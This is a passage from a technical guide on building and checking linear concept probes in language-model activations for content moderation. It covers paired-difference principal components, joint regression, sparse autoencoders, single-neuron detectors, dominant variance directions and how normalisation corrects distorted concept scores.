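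The paper then steers models with the probe's weights, which are a filter. The probe's score reached its target in every case, but a large enough step along w guarantees this, as it did for Ermellino and colleagues. In a separate test, a language model judged the generated texts, and the tuned probes controlled sentiment better than a method that represents a concept as a distribution over directions. The test did not include the difference of means, so it does not show whether a pattern would have steered better.

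For detection, a tuned ridge probe is a good default when a team has a few hundred labels and can set some aside for validation. With only a few positive examples, validation accuracy is too noisy to choose λ well, so a difference of means is safer.

### The first principal component of paired differences

With matched pairs, a builder can also compute the difference dᵢ between the two activations in each pair and take the first principal component of these differences. This is the vector w of length 1 that maximises

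Σ (w·dᵢ)²

where Σ here stands for the sum over all pairs. Squaring removes the sign, so it does not matter which text comes first in a pair. The method therefore suits pairs that are known to differ in the concept when nobody has labelled which text has more of it. For the same reason, the result may point the wrong way round, and the builder needs a few labelled examples to fix its sign.

Using the first principal component of the differences between paired texts assumes that the concept is the largest source of variation between them. This assumption can be false. For example, suppose the concept lies along the first axis and two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2). The mean difference is (1, 0), which correctly points along the concept. But the sum of squares is 2 along the first axis and 8 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the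 concept.

Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean before computing components. If the text with the concept comes first in every pair, the mean difference is the concept direction, and the software removes it. Turning off the subtraction or shuffling the order within pairs avoids this problem.

When the order within pairs is known, the difference of means uses that information and is usually better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, supports this. It compared methods for detecting concepts in the activations of two of Google's Gemma-2 models. Difference of means and trained linear probes were among the best, and methods based on principal components did far worse.

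This seems at odds with the four-point advantage that Gao and colleagues report for tuned probes over differences of means. Part of the explanation may be that AxBench measured AUROC, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. The midpoint between two averages can be a poor threshold when one group varies much more than the other.

### Separating concepts that occur together

All the methods so far treat one concept at a time, so the direction for one concept can partly reflect another that often appears in the same comments. Suppose that 40 of 100 comments contain both a threat and an insult, 10 only a threat, 10 only an insult, and 40 neither, and that a threat moves the activation by (1, 0) and an insult by (0, 1). The 50 comments with a threat average (1, 0.8) and the other 50 average (0, 0.2), so the difference of means for threat is (1, 0.6). A comment with only an insult then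 gets a threat score of 0.6, compared with 1 for a comment with only a threat.

Joint regression predicts the activations from all the labels at once:

x = c + t₁h₁ + t₂h₂ + error

Here t₁ is 1 if the comment contains a threat and 0 otherwise, t₂ is the same for insults, and c is the average activation for comments with neither. Least squares finds the vectors h₁ and h₂ that minimize the total squared error. In the example it recovers (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it effectively compares comments that contain threats with comments that don't but have the same insult label. With a single label, the formula reduces to the difference of means, so h₁ and h₂ are patterns.

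Predicting the labels from the activations instead would not stop the threat probe from using insults as evidence of a threat. A linear model that predicts several labels fits a separate weight vector for each one, and with the usual penalties these vectors are the same as those from probes trained one by one.

To detect each concept separately, a team can convert the patterns into filters. If H is the matrix with the patterns as its columns and Σ is the covariance of the errors, the filters are the columns of

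W = Σ⁻¹H(HᵀΣ⁻¹H)⁻¹

Each filter gives a score of 1 to its own pattern and 0 to the others, so an insult alone no longer raises a comment's threat score. The score's AUROC for threats may fall on traffic where threats and insults usually occur together, because insults were useful evidence there. The trade-off is worthwhile for an auditor who wants to know why a comment was flagged.

Joint regression assumes that effects add up, so the activation of a comment with both concepts moves by h₁ + h₂. A builder can check this by adding a term for the product t₁t₂ and testing whether it improves predictions on new texts. The data must also contain comments with only one of the two concepts. If the labels have correlation r, the variance of each estimated direction is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. This factor is about 1.6 in the example, where r is 0.6, and about 10 when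 r is 0.95. If insults and threats always occur together, no formula can separate them, and the builder needs to collect or write comments that contain only one.

### Concepts extracted without labels

Sometimes a team does not know which concepts to look for. It can then decompose the classifier's activations into many directions and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. An encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of feature values z, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the list:

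z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most values to zero, for example by keeping only the ten largest. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and its feature value measures how strongly that direction is present in a text.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted this method to text classifiers. Their version, ClassifSAE, also trains a small classifier that has to reproduce the original model's verdict from a subset of the features, so the features relevant to the verdict gather there. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than a tenth of the texts. They compared it with a standard sparse autoencoder and three other methods on seven language models, extracting 20 concepts each time:

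- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.
- ConceptSHAP learns directions that preserve the classifier's predictions.
- HI-Concept also rewards directions whose removal changes those predictions.

The comparison uses three measures. Completeness is the share of texts that keep their predicted label when a reconstruction from the concepts replaces the activation. Causality is how often removing one concept from the reconstruction changes the label, among texts where that concept was active. Interpretability is the average similarity between texts that activate the same concept, as measured by a separate language model. The table gives the results for BERT on AG News (news articles in four categories) and TweetEval Offensive (tweets labelled as offensive or not).

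| Method | AG News: completeness | Causality | Interpretability | Offensive tweets: completeness | Causality | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0.063 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 0.206 |
| ConceptSHAP | 99.6% | 11.4% | 0.123 | 97.0% | 0.1% | 0.205 |
| HI-Concept | 99.7% | 53.0% | 0.111 | 99.5% | 1.7% | 0.207 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 98.6% | 0.9% | 0.130 | 98.1% | 0.7% | 0.220 |
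| ClassifSAE | 99.1% | 14.3% | 0.157 | 97.8% | 10.3% | 0.249 |

Completeness is high for every method, so it hardly helps in choosing between them. Averaged over the paper's four datasets, HI-Concept had the strongest causality for most models, and Le Bail and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between causality and interpretability. The results on offensive tweets, the dataset closest to moderation, fit this pattern less well. There, ClassifSAE had stronger causality than HI-Concept for five of the seven models, and the standard autoencoder had the strongest of all the methods for two. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

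The interpretability measure also works better for news than for moderation. Two articles about football are similar in the ordinary sense, but a threat about a parking space and a threat about an election have little in common besides being threats. On the offensive tweets, three of the methods score almost the same, and their scores are about what any two tweets from the dataset would get. A low score could mean that a concept is incoherent or that it occurs in texts on many different topics.

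An auditor can use such a decomposition to find concepts they might not have thought to build a contrast set for. In one case from the paper, a fine-tuned classifier put a report on Lithuania's basketball victory over the United States under world news instead of sport. Three ClassifSAE concepts were active, two associated with sport and one with world news. The words that most activated the world news concept were the repeated initials of the news agency AFP.

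However, a concept the team cares about, such as threat, may not be among the 20. The team also has to interpret each direction from the texts that activate it. Supervised methods are usually better at detecting a concept that a team can already name and label. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features performed far worse than difference of means. A 2024 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that features had advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios when training classifiers for bioweapons content, but it recommends considering raw activations where performance matters most. A sensible approach is to use the decomposition to find candidate concepts, then build a contrast set and an ordinary probe for those that matter.

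### Single neurons as detectors

An even simpler approach is to read a single neuron. In standard language models, neurons are units inside the operation that transforms each token's vector separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the activation. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to several unrelated things.

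In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons of open-weight models to detect harmful text without training or labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions of them, and what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

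The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), addresses the old objection. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. This is reassuring for steering but less so for detection, which depends on what activates a neuron. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron adds the same name in both cases, but a moderation team that used it to detect discussion of password cracking would also flag text about the Gospel.

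Combining several neurons can make a detector more specific. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified a set of neurons important for safe behaviour in chat models, and a detector built on their activations could predict whether a reply would be harmful before the model wrote it. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activation values, so the combination of values carries information that a list of active neurons would miss. The detector again needs labelled examples to learn that combination, so it is a probe on fewer coordinates.

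Single neurons are most useful when a team has no examples of a concept, for instance in the first days of a new kind of abuse. People can check the comments that a neuron flags, and those that show the concept can be the first positives for a contrast set. These positives will over-represent whatever the neuron responds to, so the team should add cases from other sources, such as user reports, before training a probe.

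## Finding high-variance directions and asking what they encode

In many models, a few directions account for a large share of the variance in the activations. Before a team computes a concept direction, it needs to know whether such directions exist at the layer and tokens its probe reads. It also needs to know what they encode, because a high-variance direction may encode punctuation in one classifier and the predicted label in another.

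### Measuring dominance

The measurements below need activations from a few hundred ordinary texts, read at the same layer and tokens and with the same pooling as the probe. The simplest measurements are the shares of total variance held by the largest coordinate and by the first principal component. Both are useful. For the four example points used earlier, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate holds half of the variance, so neither stands out, but the first component holds 80%.

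The participation ratio combines all the components in one number. If λᵢ is the variance along component i,

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For variances of 4 and 1, the participation ratio is 25/17, or about 1.5. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of dimensions. If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly D, and adding a component with a tiny variance hardly changes it.

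Effective rank starts from each component's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give about 1.6.

In larger spaces, the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose 768 uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1, except for one with a variance of 361, which is 32% of the total. The participation ratio is 9.7 and the effective rank is 171. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the largest one has the most influence, and a share of 32% caps the ratio at 1/0.32² = 9.8. Effective rank also reflects the hundreds of small components. A participation ratio near 10 can therefore mean one dominant direction or ten equal ones, so a team should report the largest component's share of the variance alongside the ratio. Published values also differ in scale. For example, *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty,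 Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) divides both measures by the number of components, so its values lie between 0 and 1.

Too few texts make the participation ratio too low. When the data include every coordinate, the approximation that Chun and colleagues derive reduces to

1/estimate ≈ 1/number of texts + 1/true value

With 50 texts, a true value of 100 would appear as 33 and a true value of 10 as 8.3, so small values are less affected. With 240 texts, a true value of 100 would appear as 71. The corrected estimator removes most of this bias by leaving out the products in which the same text appears twice.

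Shuffling helps to tell an outlier coordinate from a direction that involves many coordinates. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shuffles each coordinate's values separately across texts, which keeps the coordinate's variance but removes its correlations with other coordinates. In the 768-coordinate example, the ratio stays near 9.7 because the dominant direction comes from a single coordinate. For a large cloud shaped like the four-point example, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2 because the dominant direction comes from the correlation that shuffling removes.

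### Where dominant directions come from

**A shared mean.** Activations at a layer tend to share a large offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the average activation for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the centre of these averages was 35 units from the origin at the start of the model and 379 units from it at the last layer. There, the typical token's average was only about 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre was from the origin.

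The activations' shared offset from zero inflates their cosine similarities, but it adds no variance, because variance is measured from the mean. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet they point in opposite directions once their mean, (100, 0), is subtracted. If a team computes principal components without subtracting the mean, the first component will mostly point towards the mean. The offset doesn't affect a difference of means because, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, any constant offset cancels.

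Papers define outlier dimensions differently. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, require a variance at least five times the average. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, require a coordinate's typical value to be among the most extreme 1% at that layer. A coordinate that is always close to 180 could meet the second definition but not the first.

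Rudman and colleagues attribute outlier dimensions to the uneven frequency of words in training data. Macocco and colleagues studied eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found 4 to 38 outlier dimensions at the last layer, out of several thousand. In most of these models, the outlier dimensions push predictions towards very common words such as "the". A guard model's verdict is a predicted word, so part of the variance at its last layer may reflect word frequency.

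**Very large activations at particular tokens.** *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Their values stay nearly constant across inputs, so they act like a bias term, a fixed number that the network adds. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B they occur at the first period, but adding a start marker when preparing the text moves them to that marker.

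Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one token with a very large activation is enough to create a dominant direction among the tokens of a text. If M is the squared length of its activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In a 100-token text where the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.99%. When they removed the computation that produces the large activation in LLaMA3 8B, the activations no longer collapsed into one direction.

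Averaging over tokens can turn this constant into a measure of length. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If a coordinate is 8,000 at the start token and close to 0 elsewhere, its average is 800 for a ten-token comment and 80 for a hundred-token comment. The average then varies enormously between comments only because their lengths differ. Excluding the start token from the average prevents this, although a large activation at the first period can have the same effect.

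Fine-tuning a classifier can spread activations out along the direction that separates the labels, as in the neural collapse described earlier. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning moves texts with different labels further apart while largely preserving the layout of the groups. None of the paper's five tasks was moderation, but a toxicity classifier should behave similarly. If the centers of two equally large groups are a distance D apart, the gap adds D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. In a space of 768 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within the groups, a gap of 40 puts about 34% of the total variance on that line, so the highest-variance direction encodes the classifier's own prediction.

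### The first evidence from similarity measures

Much of the concern about dominant directions in language models goes back to Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They wanted to know why the representations of almost any two tokens have high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of the model XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity.

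A large constant value would make all pairs look similar without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed the similarities. The table shows how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained. For comparison, it includes word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

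| Model and layer | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| Word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |

In the later layers of all four language models, one to five coordinates largely determined which tokens counted as similar. Their values were closely related to periods and to the first position in the text.

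These coordinates did not have a matching influence on the models' behaviour. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted words barely changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. But when Macocco and colleagues later set the last-layer outliers of Pythia-12b to zero, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, compared with a drop of less than half a percentage point in OPT-13b and Gemma-9b. Because the effect varies between models and neither study measured a moderation verdict, a team can't assume that a dominant coordinate is irrelevant to its own classifier's output.

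### Measurements in current open models

Reblitz-Richardson measured dominance in several open-weight chat models while studying how they come to refuse requests. Content positions are the tokens of the request. The decision token is a control token at the end of the prompt, where Reblitz-Richardson reads the refusal direction.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share at content positions | Participation ratio in the same analysis | Participation ratio at the decision token |
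|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 14.7 |

A participation ratio of 1.5 means that one principal component holds at least two thirds of the variance, compared with 32% for Llama's largest coordinate. If both figures describe the same activations, several coordinates must rise and fall together. In a separate sample of 240 texts, Llama's content positions had much higher ratios, between 26.7 and 97.3. Ratios that high are impossible when one coordinate holds 32% of the variance, so the two sets of activations must differ in their tokens or scaling. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the activations that a probe will read.

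Llama's outlier is absent at the decision token, but the activations there still vary along few directions. The participation ratio is 10.2, about 5% of its value after shuffling, which suggests strong correlations between coordinates. Trying to remove an outlier would have little effect, although someone who saw only the ratio might blame one. For a guard model, the corresponding position is the token from which it predicts its label, and a team should measure dominance there separately.

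Dominance also varies by layer and model family. Li and Subramani counted how many principal components are needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance in each layer of their models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components were enough in the middle layers, and the number rose again near the end. The number declined gradually in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components explained 40 to 90% of the variability in six models with roughly 5,000 coordinates. That analysis pooled all layers, so some of the variability may come from differences between layers rather than between texts.

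*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares the main directions of variance with the direction that determines the next word. At the final layer of a group of chat models, the angle between them averaged 73 to 82 degrees, depending on the prompts. The paper proposes that models keep high-variance information away from their predictions. The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

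### The covariance-matched null

Dominant directions also make it harder to judge whether two directions are related. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's refusal direction lies within the space spanned by three moral concepts. The auditor scales the refusal direction to length 1 and projects it onto that space. The projection's length ranges from 0, if the direction is at right angles to the space, to 1, if it lies entirely inside. To interpret this length, the auditor needs to know how long the projections of unrelated directions would be.

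Directions computed from activations tend to have large components along the directions in which the activations vary most, so they overlap even when their concepts are unrelated. They therefore tend to score higher than √(3/4096) = 0.03, the approximate score for unrelated directions spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. To account for this, Reblitz-Richardson uses a covariance-matched null, which draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. A real relationship should score above the 95th percentile of these random directions' scores. To draw one such direction, an auditor can subtract the mean from each activation, multiply each result by a separate random number from a standard normal distribution, and add up the products.

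In models with strong outliers, this null can be too high to be useful. It was 0.26 in OLMo-3 but 0.92 in Qwen, where almost every random direction contained the dominant coordinate. The same problem affects cosines. Qwen's directions for ethics and for morality had a cosine of 0.90, which does not show close agreement because the 95th percentile for pairs of random directions was 0.995.

Comparing scores with the null can also show that a test does not work at a particular position. At OLMo-3's decision token, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and projected it onto the moral space. These known positives should have scored high, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557. A typical random direction would score roughly √(3/14.7) = 0.45, where 14.7 is the participation ratio, so the test could not distinguish moral directions from random ones. A low score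 for refusal at this position would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance lowered the null only to 0.52, because the null was high due to the small number of directions, not an outlier.

A low participation ratio is a reason to doubt the test, but the known positive shows whether the test works. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at its decision token, yet its known positive scored 0.53, above a null of 0.48. The evidence comes from one research programme, which demonstrated each problem on only one or two models, and it is unclear how often the known-positive check would reject a position where a real relationship exists. Still, the check takes little work. Before a team concludes that its classifier's verdict is unrelated to threat, it can compute a second threat direction from another source of comments and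 test whether the two are more similar than random directions are.

### Artefact, label, format or subject

Researchers disagree about whether dominant directions are meaningful. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a direction's importance to the network with the information it carries about the text. For example, a large constant at the start token could be essential to the network but carry no information about the text, because it is the same for every comment.

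Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether these constants are necessary. One theory is that they arise because a model uses the same vector as working memory and as storage for its answer. Vemula trained small language models with a separate, protected vector for the answer, and the large start-token activation reappeared there. Vemula takes this as evidence that the activation has a function. But another model in the experiment, with a different change to its attention, had almost no concentration on the start token and predicted text about equally well. This suggests that the activation develops readily but isn't necessary.

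Rudman and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that dominant coordinates can carry a classifier's label. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two labels each, then tried to predict the label by thresholding the single coordinate with the most variance. The table shows accuracy on two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | Reviews: full model | Reviews: one coordinate | Questions: full model | Questions: one coordinate |
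|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT | 91.9% | 84.3% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| BERT | 91.9% | 77.6% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa | 94.4% | 63.9% | 92.8% | 59.7% |

In BERT, a threshold on the coordinate with the fifth-largest variance did almost as well as the full model on the question task. Coordinates with more variance generally predicted the label better. Rudman and colleagues conclude that a single outlier coordinate can drive the model's decision, but the threshold result shows only that the label can be read from that coordinate.

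They also found that outliers usually remained outliers after fine-tuning. A coordinate that mostly reflected punctuation in the original model may therefore encode the label in the classifier built from it. A team that removes all outliers as noise could delete much of what its classifier has learned.

Other dominant directions reflect format. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) removed the first principal component at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat while it answered multiple-choice questions. The content of the answer stayed the same in 87% of cases, but 62% of the answers gained or lost stock phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response". Removing the first three components had a larger effect, and the model began to assess each option in turn.

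*False Sense of Security* (2025) compared malicious prompts with cleaned versions that had the same structure but a harmless meaning. On a plot of the leading principal components, the malicious prompts clustered with their cleaned versions, while malicious prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. A moderation team that saw such clusters in its own data might mistake different prompt templates for different kinds of harm.

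Some large coordinates respond to subject matter. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) looked at the tokens with the highest values in individual coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. One coordinate responded to numbers and mathematical symbols, and another to biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". In a moderation classifier, such a coordinate might separate comments about football from comments about politics.

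Roh and colleagues also set single coordinates to zero at every layer. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy on exam questions from 73.3% to 22.0%. They interpret this as evidence of specialised knowledge, but zeroing a coordinate can remove a large constant along with any information about the subject, and losing the constant could be what breaks the model. In a biology question given to Gemma, for example, the coordinate they associate with the topic had a value of 2,048 at the start token and only 147 at "biology".

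These findings are compatible because they concern different models, layers and tokens. A finding about what a dominant direction encodes in one model is therefore only a hypothesis about other models.

### Testing a direction that resists naming

A team can start by scoring several hundred comments along the direction and reading the top 30, the bottom 30 and 30 from the middle. The middle group helps show whether a feature shared by comments at one extreme is unusual or common throughout the data. One person can then propose a name for what the direction encodes, and another can use that name to sort new comments into high and low without seeing their scores. If the sorting is little better than chance, the name is wrong or describes only the extremes.

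The next step is to correlate the scores with simple properties:

- the number of tokens, and 1 divided by that number if the probe averages over tokens
- the position of the token the probe reads, and of the first period or line break
- the amount of punctuation, capital letters and quoted text
- the source, template and subject of the comment
- the classifier's own output, preferably before its conversion to a probability

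Rank correlation is safer than ordinary correlation here, because a few extreme values cannot determine the result. With 500 comments, about one unrelated property in 20 will have a correlation beyond ±0.09. Testing ten components against six properties would produce about three such results by chance, so a team should confirm any correlation on new comments.

If a direction correlates strongly with the classifier's output, this suggests that fine-tuning increased the variance along it to separate the labels. This explanation is more likely if activations varied less along the direction before fine-tuning, or if they vary little among comments with the same verdict. A direction that encodes only the verdict will also correlate with length if toxic comments on the platform are usually short. Comparing short and long comments with the same verdict helps to show whether the direction encodes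 length or the verdict.

The last test is to ablate the direction while the classifier runs. If v is the direction scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation, the change is

x → x − ((x − μ)·v)v

This gives every text the average value along v. Setting the value to zero instead could push activations far outside their normal range. For example, the largest contributor in XLNet's final layer averages 180.

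The test needs a control that moves each activation the same distance in a random direction. Reblitz-Richardson used this control in a related experiment that added directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations. The harm direction changed none of the model's decisions to refuse or comply, while some random directions of the same length changed more than half. Without a control, a team might attribute a change in verdicts to the direction's meaning when any push of that size would have caused it.

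The results of these tests can be combined with the measures of dominance to identify a likely source.

| Observation | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Large average value but little variance | Shared mean or constant bias |
| Dominance disappears without the start token or first period | Very large activations at those tokens |
| Scores follow 1 divided by the number of tokens | Averaging over a token with a very large activation |
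| Scores follow the classifier's output, and the direction grew during fine-tuning | Stretching along the label |
| Scores separate templates or sources with similar content | Format |
| Removal changes the output no more than the random control | Information the classifier makes little use of at that layer |

A direction can have several sources at once, and some directions will match none of these descriptions. The team should leave those unnamed and record each one's layer, tokens and share of variance. A name like "hostility" based on a few extreme comments could mislead whoever later decides whether to remove the direction.

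## How a dominant direction distorts a concept score, and how to correct it

A direction that has nothing to do with a concept can still ruin the concept's score if its variance is large. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y. The average of x is −1 in harmless comments and +1 in threats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The standard deviation of y is 10, and its average is the same in both groups, so it contains no information about threat. A probe that reads only x has an AUROC of 0.998.

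A team that doesn't know this computes the difference of means from 50 threats and 50 harmless comments. Along x it correctly gets about 2. Along y the true difference is 0, but sampling error typically adds 10 × √(2/50) = 2. The direction is therefore about (2, 2), and the score is 2x + 2y. The average scores of the two groups differ by 4, but the scores within each group have a spread of 20, almost all of it from y. The AUROC falls to about 0.56. For example, a harmless comment at (−1, 10) scores 18, while a threat at (1, 0) scores 2.

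The estimate improves slowly as examples are added. With 5,000 texts per group, the typical error along y is still 0.2, and the AUROC is 0.90. Another team with its own 100 texts could just as easily get (2, −2), a direction at right angles to the first team's.

The team can solve the problem with the original 100 texts by dividing each coordinate by its spread. The error along y shrinks from 2 to 0.2, while the difference along x grows from 2 to 4. The AUROC returns to 0.998, or to 0.997 if the team computes the spread over all the texts together, which for x includes the gap between the groups.

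### A confound in the dominant coordinate

Now suppose the threats in the contrast set are also longer than the harmless comments, which raises their y by 5 on average. With enough texts to make sampling error negligible, the difference of means is (2, 5). This direction has an AUROC of 0.66 on texts like the training data and 0.52 on traffic where threats are not longer than other comments.

Fisher's discriminant corrects for covariance. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, it divides the difference in means on each coordinate by the variance within the groups. This gives the weights (2/0.25, 5/100) = (8, 0.05). With these weights, the AUROC is 0.9978 on the training data and 0.9975 on the new traffic, so the correction removes nearly all of the distortion.

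The correction works here because length is weak evidence of a threat. Length moves y by only half its spread, while threat moves x by four times its spread. But the formula does not identify length as a confound, and it can make a low-variance confound worse. Suppose the generated threats share a turn of phrase that raises another coordinate by 1, and this coordinate has a spread of only 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1), and its AUROC is 0.997 on traffic where the phrase is no more common in threats than in other text. The corrected direction is (8, 16), so the phrase now adds as much to the score as a threat does, and the AUROC falls to 0.977.

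### Effects on other methods

Cosine similarity is particularly vulnerable to a dominant direction. Suppose the first coordinate of each text measures threat and the second measures its position along the dominant direction. A threat at (1, 10) and a harmless comment at (−1, 10) then have a cosine of 0.98, while two threats at (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98. Scoring texts by their cosine with the concept direction gives distorted results even if that direction is perfect. A threat at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction (1, 0), but one at (1, 10) has a cosine of only 0.10, although both contain the same amount of threat.

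Methods based on principal components give the wrong direction. Across all the texts, the variance is 1.25 along x and 100 along y, so the first component is almost exactly y and its AUROC is about 0.5. Taking differences within pairs helps only if the two texts in each pair have similar values of y.

Logistic regression is less vulnerable because it can learn that y does not predict the label. However, the ridge penalty depends on the scale of the coordinates. To contribute a spread of 1 to the score, x needs a weight of 2 and y a weight of 0.1. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 400 times smaller when the same contribution comes from y. As the penalty increases, the direction approaches the difference of means and takes on the same faults.

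Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive this preference for any number of coordinates. They also show that turning off the penalty may not remove the preference. When a linear probe can separate the training texts perfectly, gradient descent on the unpenalised loss converges to the separating direction with the widest margin, which also favours high-variance coordinates.

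A sparse autoencoder can miss the concept because it learns to reconstruct activations. In the example, y accounts for 98.8% of the variance, so an autoencoder that reconstructed y perfectly and ignored x would have an error of only 1.2%.

A large constant offset causes a different problem. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features that never activate on any input, which researchers call dead features. If one coordinate is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a feature with a starting weight of +0.01 on that coordinate is always active, and one with −0.01 never is. They measure the severity of the offset with

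γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average activation and σ is the vector of the coordinates' spreads. In their model, about Φ(−4.26/γ) of the features start with values that no input in a sample of 100,000 can push above zero, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is almost none at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 8. More features are dead in autoencoders that keep only the largest few values, because the same features win for every input.

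Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the share of features dead at the start of training was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second. Training can revive these features, but in simulations with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% were still dead after two million steps. The severe cases were mostly protein, genomic and vision models. Every language model in the main comparison had a setting that left no dead features, so dead features are a less likely explanation for a missing concept in a text classifier. Computing γ before training an autoencoder is still worthwhile, since it takes only a sample of activations.

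### Probes that failed without normalisation

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a similar distortion in chat models. They wanted to know whether a model's rating of its own state, such as how happy it is from 0 to 9, agrees with a probe for that state. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposing system prompts, for example one sad and one happy. They averaged the activations over each answer and computed the direction coordinate by coordinate:

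vⱼ ∝ (mean⁺ⱼ − mean⁻ⱼ) / ½(variance⁺ⱼ + variance⁻ⱼ)

The plus and minus signs mark the two system prompts. Dividing the difference of means by each coordinate's variance gives the same scores as dividing each coordinate of every activation by its standard deviation, then computing the difference of means and using it to score the rescaled activations. In the two-coordinate example, dividing by the variance changes the difference of means from (2, 2) to (8, 0.02).

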